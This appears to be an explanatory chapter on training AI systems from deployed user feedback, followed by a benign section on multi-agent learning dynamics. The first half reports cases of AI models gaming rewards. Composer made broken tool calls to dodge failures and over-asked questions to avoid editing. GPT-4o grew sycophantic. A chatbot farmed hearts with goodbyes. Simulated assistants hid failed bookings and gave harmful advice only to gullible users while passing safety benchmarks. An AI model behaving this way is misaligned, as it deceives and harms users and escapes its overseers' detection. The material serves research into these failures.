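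In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), converts what users did into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day and keep the training data on-policy or nearly so.

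In an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or error margins, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller changes are.

They also describe two loopholes. One involved the tool calls Composer makes, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so these examples never brought a negative reward, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

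A simple model with made-up numbers shows why making broken calls helped the agent. Suppose a task succeeds with probability p, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for trying is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A broken call gets the attempt discarded, so it adds nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. The agent therefore does better by making a broken call whenever p is below one half.

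Suppose an agent earns 1 for each task it completes, loses 1 for each it fails, and gets 0 for each it skips. Out of 100 tasks, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. The agent has a 0.9 probability of completing an easy task and a 0.2 probability of completing a hard one. On average, an agent that tries them all earns 60 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.6 = 24 and completes 62 tasks. An agent that skips the hard ones earns twice the measured reward, 48, but completes only 54 tasks for its users.

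Learning in this model is stable. The odds of success don't depend on the policy and the discard rule never changes, so each kind of task is an ordinary bandit, and policy gradient converges on the action with the higher reward. It doesn't diverge or oscillate, as it can when a learner has to approximate. But because the reward is flawed, the agent learns to avoid hard tasks. With exact updates and a learning rate of 1, an agent that starts out trying a hard task half the time tries it less than 10% of the time after 22 updates.

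Cursor fixed this loophole by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1 in the simple model, trying is better for every p above zero.

The second loophole was harder to close. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

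The first repair wouldn't work here. If asking a question carried the same penalty as a failed edit, the agent would guess even when it had almost no idea what the user wanted. With a penalty of 0.2, it would ask only when p was below 0.4. The right penalty depends on how much an interruption bothers the user. Any value the developer picks creates a new reward function with its own optimum, so the agent starts learning again and may find another loophole.

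### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

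An invented example shows how that can happen. An accurate answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

accurate: 1 − 0.4w  flattering: 0.7 + 0.2w

Training favours the flattering answer once w is above 0.5. If w starts at 0.35, two changes that each add 0.1 are harmless separately, but together they raise w to 0.55.

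Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive signals. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore used both loops, first changing the prompt and then replacing the weights.

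In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour even when A/B tests look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The episode doesn't show whether he is right, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

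### Hearts and goodbyes

In a cleaner experiment on real users at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, but people who give more of them are more likely to keep using the product. The researchers then trained three versions of the same chatbot, differing only in the weight given to this prediction alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

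| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart when a good conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot could exploit it by saying goodbye without having a good conversation first. In some chats, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on the Love signal asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

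Meta's developers had similar problems with its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, each trained partly on conversations with the previous one. The developers concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and click it on the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions. Users also click it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

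Their main reward model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators, could also fail. It scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50–65%. But when users tried version 12, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. A second warning sign was that a reward model trained on internal conversations scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting.

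Nie and colleagues call the overall process "fundamentally stable and convergent", because bad trends such as needless refusals or too many emojis usually disappeared within a few versions. But staff monitored these trends and changed the data and guidelines in response, so the results don't show that the training loop would correct itself without their intervention. The goal was engagement, which isn't necessarily good for the user.

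### Targeting a few users

In these cases, anyone who looked could see the learned behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to behave badly only with users who would reward it. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and their feedback. In each iteration, they collected conversations with the latest model, labelled especially good and bad ones according to the simulated feedback, and trained the model on those labels. They repeated this until the reward levelled off.

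| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user tries the action and enjoys it at first | To leave out its harms, so that more users try it |
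| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations and grew more extreme as training went on. In a later experiment in the therapy setting, only some of the users were gameable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful answers while behaving properly with everyone else.

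Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable give +1 to a harmful answer and −1 to a responsible one, and the other 98% do the reverse. A model that is always responsible earns an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that is always harmful earns −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the answer it rewards earns 1. This targeting raises the average by only 0.04, but it raises the reward in each conversation with a gameable user by 2, so even this small group provides a strong training signal. An A/B test that measured average approval would show a slight improvement.

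The change also didn't show up on public safety benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, and that their simulated advice-seekers are unrealistic. They didn't use real people because of cost and ethical problems. Most of their conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse. They found similar harm with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

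Han and colleagues' test supports one part of the argument, that rewarding a model for real users' reactions can teach it a trick that wins approval. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more vulnerable than usual. But the researchers didn't examine whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, so the test doesn't replicate the targeting result.

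### Repairs that move the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned a subtler way to avoid negative feedback, which was to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In the therapy and political settings, the model learned to give plainly harmful answers even though it had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter let through.

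A fix can also miss the cause of the problem. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their chatbot from using more and more emojis by hiding all emojis from the reward model. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

Penalising the unwanted behaviour directly may work better. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activity to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a chatbot for comments on poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Choosing from more responses made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less when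 the penalty was included.

That experiment selected among answers from a fixed model. A model trained against the penalty for a long time could learn forms of flattery that the classifier misses, much as the booking assistant got around its filter.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to sustain, because people trying to get work done will notice that something is wrong, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each hack amounts to a "bug report".

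The GPT-4o episode gives this some support. OpenAI's own checks missed the problem, but two days of wider use made it clear. Programmers are also well placed to judge code because they can run it, and Cursor measures whether they keep it.

But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of Cursor's loopholes it didn't. Users' annoyance at broken tool calls couldn't affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. A hack becomes a bug report only if somebody notices it, and a fall in editing across all users is much easier to notice than harmful advice to 2% of them.

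Users can also approve of a hack. Meta's users sent more hearts to the less helpful chatbot, and OpenAI's test users liked a sycophantic one. In the booking simulation, users approved because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. Processing the feedback better wouldn't have helped, because the feedback was mistaken.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows that learning from users' reactions depends heavily on what users can see. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the request and the simulated user's reaction. In a shopping task, where users knew whether they had received the right product, an early version of this judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the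 user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five runs performed nearly as well for two weeks as training on true outcomes, but performance then faded because there were too few lessons.

In a customer-service task, users saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the user had thanked the agent. So a judge that interprets users accurately can still accept failures when users don't know what happened.

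*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises this concern for agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. It calls such a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. A reward function for banking would bring the child 10, and one for medicine would bring 1. The child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, so it chooses the answer, instead of learning it, by asking the mother, and gets 10.

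A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. If both parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals which career they favour. A process can be unriggable but still influenceable. In one such case, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each is still equally likely, so the expected reward function doesn't change, but the agent will now be rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

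A customer's thank-you doesn't meet the stricter condition, because the assistant's wording can change it. A record of whether the flight was booked comes closer to meeting it, if the assistant can't write to the record without making a booking. Cursor's argument is therefore stronger when the reward depends on an outcome that users can check than when it depends on how an answer makes them feel.

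### When the users change too

A deployed system can learn to please its existing users, but it can also change who its users are and what they want. Williams and colleagues mention this as auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that the learner's own behaviour changes the data it will later receive. They take the term from a 2020 paper by David Krueger and others.

In an invented example, 40% of a chatbot's users prefer flattery and 60% prefer candour, and each approves only of the kind of answer they prefer. The company deploys a flattering version, and each month it keeps 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. After three months, 53% of the remaining users prefer flattery, so the approval rate has risen from 40% to 53%. It rose because 35% of the users left, most of whom preferred candour, and not because the model improved or anyone changed their mind.

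Training on majority approval would have made the chatbot candid at the start, but it now keeps the chatbot flattering because most of the remaining users prefer flattery. If a candid version drives away the other group at the same rate, it also ends up with mostly users who prefer it, so both versions are performatively stable. The company's final version depends on what it deployed first. A seven-day A/B test, the length Meta used for its character chatbots, would show only the first week of this change in users.

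A reward model can go out of date quickly, as data from those chatbots show. A model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in that batch with 72.5% accuracy. On the next three batches its accuracy was only 56–58%, where guessing would give 50%. On live conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%. Nie and colleagues suggest that either the data had shifted or the task was harder. We can't tell from these figures how much of any shift the chatbot caused, because the product was changing too, for instance by adding image generation. Each time the developers retrained the reward model on a new batch, it became accurate on that batch but was again much less accurate on the next.

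## What happens when several agents learn at the same time?

When several agents learn at the same time, each adjusts its policy to its own rewards, and every adjustment alters the rewards the others receive. The simplest way to train them is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent method such as Q-learning and treats the others as part of its environment. Developers often use it because it scales to many agents, but as Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) point out in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, the agents lose the convergence guarantee each would have had alone.

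### Why the single-agent theorem no longer applies

The Q-learner settled on rock because its opponent played scissors 60% of the time. Suppose the opponent is also learning, and switches to paper after the Q-learner has played rock for 1,000 rounds. The rules of the game haven't changed, but the average reward for rock falls from 0.4 to −1. The proof that Q-learning converges relies on the true values staying fixed. Here they change, partly because of what the Q-learner has learned.

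The learning rates that the theorem requires can make this worse. With γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1/i, the agent's estimate for rock is the average of all the rewards it has received for playing rock. The agent keeps playing rock until that average falls from 0.4 to 0, the estimate for scissors, which takes 400 losses in a row. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it would take only four losses, but an agent with a constant rate never stops reacting to noise.

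### Two learners and a spiral

Even without any noise, two learners can move away from an equilibrium that both could reach. Suppose one player chooses a number x and the other a number y. The first player receives xy and the second loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, since otherwise at least one player could gain by changing its number. Each player takes gradient steps of size 0.1, and both move at once:

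x ← x + 0.1y  y ← y − 0.1x

Each step would improve the player's payoff if the other stood still. But the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

So every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, and the distance doubles in about 140 steps. Each step also rotates (x, y) by 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so the players complete a circuit in about 63 steps and end it 37% further out.

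Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With steps of 0.01, the distance takes about 13,900 steps to double, and each circuit ends 3% further out. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players follow a circle forever.

Shrinking the steps over time doesn't help either. With a learning rate of 1/i at step i, which satisfies both conditions of the Q-learning theorem, the distance from the equilibrium levels off at about 1.9 times its starting value. The angles still add up to infinity, so the players never stop circling, but each circuit takes hundreds of times as many steps as all the earlier ones combined. In a run of ordinary length, the players would appear to have settled at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

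### Orbits in matching pennies

In a real game the players choose probabilities, which can't grow without limit. A standard learning rule for this case is multiplicative weights. After each round, the player multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × payoff), where the payoff is what that action would have earned, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

In matching pennies, let p be the matcher's probability of heads and q the opponent's. With infinitely small steps, the quantity

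p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

never changes. It equals 0.0625 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, and is smaller everywhere else. If the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it is 0.0225, so they can never reach the equilibrium. They pass through p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, then p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, then p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and return to where they began.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version of this for "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules in which the player chooses the policy that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme policies. Different penalties give different rules, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting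 point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours.

The proof relies on two facts. First, a quantity like the product above is conserved, which keeps the players at a distance from the equilibrium. Second, a set of starting points, described by how much better each action has done so far than the others, changes shape as the players learn but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a single point. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player has one fixed action.

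These players are all no-regret learners. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that their average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. For multiplicative weights with two actions the constant is ln 2, so by time 100 the average regret is below 0.007. The time averages of the players' strategies also approach the equilibrium. In the game with payoff xy, for example, x changes at rate y in continuous time, so the average of y over a period equals the change in x divided by the length of the period. Since the point (x, y) stays on a circle, the change in x is bounded, and the average goes to zero as the period grows. Both results are about averages and don't describe what the players are doing at any particular moment.

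### From orbits to outward motion

A program takes steps of finite size, which turn the orbit into an outward spiral, as happened with x and y. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when the equilibrium uses every action, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. Near even odds in matching pennies, the logarithms of the two players' odds follow the same update as x and y. With η = 0.1, players who start one percentage point from even odds swing between about 42% and 58% heads after about 420 rounds.

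*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that the step-by-step rule doesn't behave like its continuous version for any constant step size, however small, contrary to what researchers had expected. The players in these results respond to expected payoffs. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) reports that policies still diverge from the set of equilibria when players draw their actions at random and then see what every action would have earned.

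The outward motion also makes play hard to predict. In the xy game, each step multiplies the area of a patch of starting points by 1.01, so the patch doubles in area every 70 steps. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) uses this kind of expansion to show that multiplicative weights with a constant step size is Lyapunov chaotic in zero-sum games, meaning that tiny differences in the players' accumulated payoffs grow exponentially. This is a weaker property than chaos in a bounded space, because the accumulated payoffs can drift without limit. Even so, the players' behaviour on a given day can't be usefully predicted, although their long-run averages stay close to equilibrium. Changing the learning rule can make the players converge in zero-sum games, as with the regularisation in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information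 Games* (2020).

### Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages can fail to converge. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's action frequencies so far. In a version of his game, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match, and nothing otherwise. The second earns 1 if its number is one higher than the first player's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3, and nothing otherwise.

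Suppose both players start with 1. The second player learns to pick 2, the first follows to 2, the second moves on to 3, the first follows, and so on round the circle. Each player responds only once the other's new action has become more frequent than the old one, which takes longer as the history grows. In the long run, each stage lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The frequencies therefore never converge, just as they didn't for the agent that played heads and tails in runs of doubling length.

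The only equilibrium of this game is for both players to choose at random, which earns each of them one third of a point per round. In the cycle, one player or the other scores every round, so together they earn one point per round instead of two thirds. So players who fail to converge aren't necessarily worse off than at an equilibrium.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In matching pennies, two numbers describe both players' policies, and in continuous time the conserved quantity confines those policies to a closed curve. Rock-paper-scissors needs four numbers, two for each player. One conserved quantity still leaves three dimensions, which is enough for a path that never repeats.

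Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found such paths in 2002. In their version of the game, a tie can also give each player a small gain or loss. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* summarises their finding that the learning path can be simple or complex depending on where the players start, and can be chaotic in the zero-sum case. Two pairs of players with almost identical starting policies can therefore end up playing quite differently.

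Despite this chaos, each player's average payoff approaches the value it could guarantee itself. The conserved quantity keeps the players at a constant distance from the equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) contrast this chaos with a more harmful kind that they found among agents with closely aligned interests.

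Their setting resembles many drivers choosing each day between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers take it. Suppose the roads are equally fast when 60% of drivers take the first. If all drivers use multiplicative weights and learn at the same rate, then after a day when a share x takes the first road, each driver multiplies the odds of taking it next time by e^(−a(x − 0.6)), where a measures how fast they learn. If the share starts at 70% and the drivers learn slowly, with a = 5, it moves to 59% and then 60%, and stays there. If they learn fast, with a = 20, they all leave the crowded road together and crowd the other one, so the share moves to 24%, 99.8%, 13%, 99.9% and 38%.

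Bielawski and colleagues allow drivers to differ in their starting policies and learning rates. They prove that if the two roads have different cost functions, fast enough learning leads to chaos. The average share of drivers on each road still converges to its equilibrium, but average travel costs are higher than at equilibrium because most trips are on crowded days. Slower learning solves the problem here, whereas in a zero-sum game it would only delay the spiral. In their simulations, chaotic traffic was sometimes more efficient than regularly cycling traffic.

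### How common is chaos?

These games were chosen because they cause trouble. To find out what is typical, Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied two-player games with random payoffs in 2013, and Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to any number of players. In each game they draw the payoffs once at random and then keep them fixed. Each player gives every action a score Q and updates all the scores every round:

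Q(a) ← (1 − α) × Q(a) + expected payoff of a

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where the intensity of choice β determines how strongly the player favours actions with high scores. The memory loss α determines how fast old payoffs fade. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago still has 37% of its original weight, and with α = 0.1 it has almost none.

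A third parameter, Γ, describes how closely the players' interests agree. With P players, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is Γ/(P − 1). At Γ = −1 the payoffs always add up to zero, at Γ = 0 they are unrelated, and at Γ = P − 1 all players receive the same payoff.

For two players, Galla and Farmer found three main patterns. Players with short memories and strongly opposed interests converged to a unique pair of policies. Players with long memories and less strongly opposed interests went into limit cycles or chaos. Players with long memories and aligned interests converged to one of many possible outcomes, depending on where they started.

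Sanders and colleagues found a similar range with three players, each with 20 actions. In these examples β is 0.05:

| Memory loss α | Γ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | Quick convergence |
| 0.038 | −0.5 | A limit cycle with a long period |
| 0.037 | −0.5 | Chaos in a few dimensions |
| 0.01 | −0.5 | Chaos in many dimensions |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | A long stretch that looked chaotic, then sudden convergence |

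In the many-dimensional case, the probability that a player chose a given action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰, so the player could use it often in one period and almost never in another.

The simulations have to stay small, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. For larger games, Sanders and colleagues calculated the levels of memory loss and payoff correlation at which players stop converging to a unique outcome, assuming that each player has a very large number of actions. The range in which they converge shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. The researchers conclude that chaos and other complex behaviour may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

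That conclusion applies to games where every player's payoff depends on every other player's action and the payoffs have no structure beyond the correlation Γ. Most real interactions have more structure. On the other hand, Sanders and colleagues gave their players exact expected payoffs, and they expect noisy feedback to make complex behaviour more frequent.

### Two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

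In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Goll and colleagues used a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Two independent Q-learners play the game repeatedly. Neither agent can see past moves, so each has just two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each agent chooses its action by softmax at a fixed temperature T = 1. After each round, it updates only the Q-value of the action it took, with a learning rate of 0.01.

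With γ = 0.8, the agents didn't converge. In one run, they started out cooperating with probabilities 0.5 and 0.48. After a few hundred steps, one agent almost always defected and the other cooperated about a quarter of the time. This lasted about 70,000 steps, and then both policies began to oscillate and never stopped.

In another run, the agents started at 0.9 and 0.7, seemed to learn mutual cooperation, and kept cooperating for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and the agents went through the same lopsided phase before ending in the same oscillation. If the experiment had stopped after a million steps, cooperation would have looked stable.

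Goll and colleagues call such phases metastable, meaning that the system stays almost unchanged for a very long time without being at a resting point. This happens because an agent rarely updates the value of an action it rarely takes. If both agents always cooperate, the Q-value for cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Always defecting against a partner who always cooperated would be worth 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, so an agent with accurate values would mostly defect. But if its estimate for defecting is still 3, it defects only about once in 160,000 rounds. Each defection raises the estimate by only 0.14, so the policy looks constant while the estimate slowly rises.

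For this reason, Goll and colleagues recommend checking every Q-value, not just the policy, before concluding that a system has settled. Starting the agents with Q-values around 25, the most that any sequence of rewards could be worth, eliminated the metastable phases but not the oscillations. A separate question, relevant to pricing algorithms, is whether Q-learners that can see past moves sustain cooperation for longer.

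### Why the oscillations depend on the discount factor

To explain the oscillations, Goll and colleagues replaced the random updates with their average. An agent updates an action only when it takes it, so the average change in Q(a) is

0.01 × π(a) × ( expected reward of a + γ × max Q(b) − Q(a) )

These equations have one resting point, at which both agents cooperate 22.7% of the time. The discount factor γ affects the stability of this point but not its position. With T = 1, the point is stable for γ below about 0.75. Above that, it becomes unstable and a stable limit cycle appears around it. At γ = 0.8, two identical agents still reach the resting point under these equations, but the slightest difference between them leads to the cycle.

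The discount factor matters because each Q-value includes the expected future. If the other agent's policy stayed fixed, each Q-value would approach a target equal to

expected reward of a + γ/(1 − γ) × expected reward of the best action

The second term is the same for both actions, so it would cancel if both Q-values were up to date. But the agent updates the Q-value of its usual action much faster than the other, so when its partner's behaviour changes, the first follows the new target and the second lags behind. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 0 at γ = 0 and 4 at γ = 0.8, so a higher discount factor turns the same change in reward into a larger temporary error.

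This produces the cycle. Suppose agent 2 almost always defects. On the rare occasions when it cooperates, its Q-value for cooperating slowly rises, until it cooperates more often. That raises both of agent 1's targets. Agent 1 mostly defects, so its Q-value for defecting rises first and it almost stops cooperating. This lowers agent 2's targets. Agent 2 also mostly defects, so its Q-value for defecting falls first and it cooperates sharply more. The agents have then swapped roles, and the process repeats.

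### The earlier equations described another algorithm

Researchers had been modelling Q-learners with simpler equations since 2003, when Karl Tuyls and others derived a version of the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution, from Q-learning. Those equations leave out γ and predict that the agents in this Prisoner's Dilemma converge within a few hundred steps. Goll and colleagues trace the difference to an unstated assumption in the derivation that the agent updates all its Q-values at every step. This assumption removes the factor π(a).

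Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls noticed the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equations. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning uses larger learning rates for rarer actions, so that all Q-values adjust at the same average rate. A second set of equations, from 2019, describes agents that hold their policies fixed while they collect a batch of experience and then update every action in it. It matches the agents' behaviour well for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for much smaller ones.

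A designer who wants convergence can use either variant. But Goll and colleagues regard such changes as leaving the underlying problem unsolved, because each agent's environment still changes as the others learn. Many results about "Q-learning" in games concern the simplified equations, so they have to be read with care.

### How exploration calms the dynamics

An agent with a softmax policy and a positive temperature never stops exploring, and this pulls its policy back towards even odds. A similar pull can stop the spiral in the xy game. Suppose each player also shrinks its own number by 1% at every step:

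x ← 0.99x + 0.1y  y ← 0.99y − 0.1x

Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the distance halves about every 140 steps instead of doubling.

In a game, the resting point of softmax learners is a quantal response equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, each player takes each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/T), where the reward is the action's expected payoff given the other players' policies. Better actions get more probability, but every action gets some. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating. With T = 1, the equilibrium therefore satisfies

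p = 1/(1 + e^(1 + p))

and the solution is p = 0.227, the resting point that Goll and colleagues found. As T falls to zero, p falls to zero too, which is the Nash equilibrium. As T grows, p approaches one half.

A game can have several quantal response equilibria when T is small. With enough exploration, only one remains and the learners converge to it from any start. How much is enough depends on the payoffs and on who plays with whom. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, consider agents on a network, each of which plays the same two-player game with all its neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs. They prove that the continuous-time version of softmax Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's temperature satisfies

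T > δ × ρ

Here δ measures how far the two-player game is from zero-sum. If a matrix lists the sum of the two players' payoffs for every pair of actions, δ is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game δ is 0, so any positive temperature works. The spectral radius ρ measures how densely the network is connected. It is 2 for a ring of any size and N − 1 if all N agents play with one another.

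In one of their test games, a variant of Sato and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors, one player gains 0.5 from a tie and the other loses 0.3. The two players' payoffs sum to zero in every other outcome, so δ = 0.2. For 200 agents in a ring, a temperature above 0.4 is enough to meet the condition. If all 200 play with one another, the temperature must be above 39.8.

Part of this difference arises because an agent with 199 opponents adds up 199 payoffs, so its rewards are larger and a given temperature has less effect on its choices. If each agent received the average payoff instead of the sum, the condition would be T > 0.2 for both networks. The more informative finding is that the number of agents doesn't matter by itself. A very large population can converge at a low temperature as long as each agent has few opponents.

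Leonte and colleagues apply this to random networks, where every pair of agents has the same chance of being connected. The main term in the bound on ρ is then the average number of opponents. In simulations of the rock-paper-scissors variant with a 5% chance of each connection, a temperature below 2 was enough for more than 150 agents to converge, with seven or eight opponents each on average. With a 75% chance, convergence could fail with as few as 25 agents, who have 18 opponents each on average. When the network was divided into communities, agents in sparsely connected communities settled at lower temperatures than those in dense ones, so a designer might be able to give each community its own exploration rate.

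The condition guarantees convergence but isn't necessary for it. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it requires a temperature above about 9.4, but Goll and colleagues found a stable resting point at every temperature when they analysed the simplified equations. A more serious limitation is that Leonte and colleagues' theorem covers the simplified algorithm, in which agents update all their Q-values every round. It doesn't cover ordinary Q-learning, which kept oscillating in the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1 and γ = 0.8.

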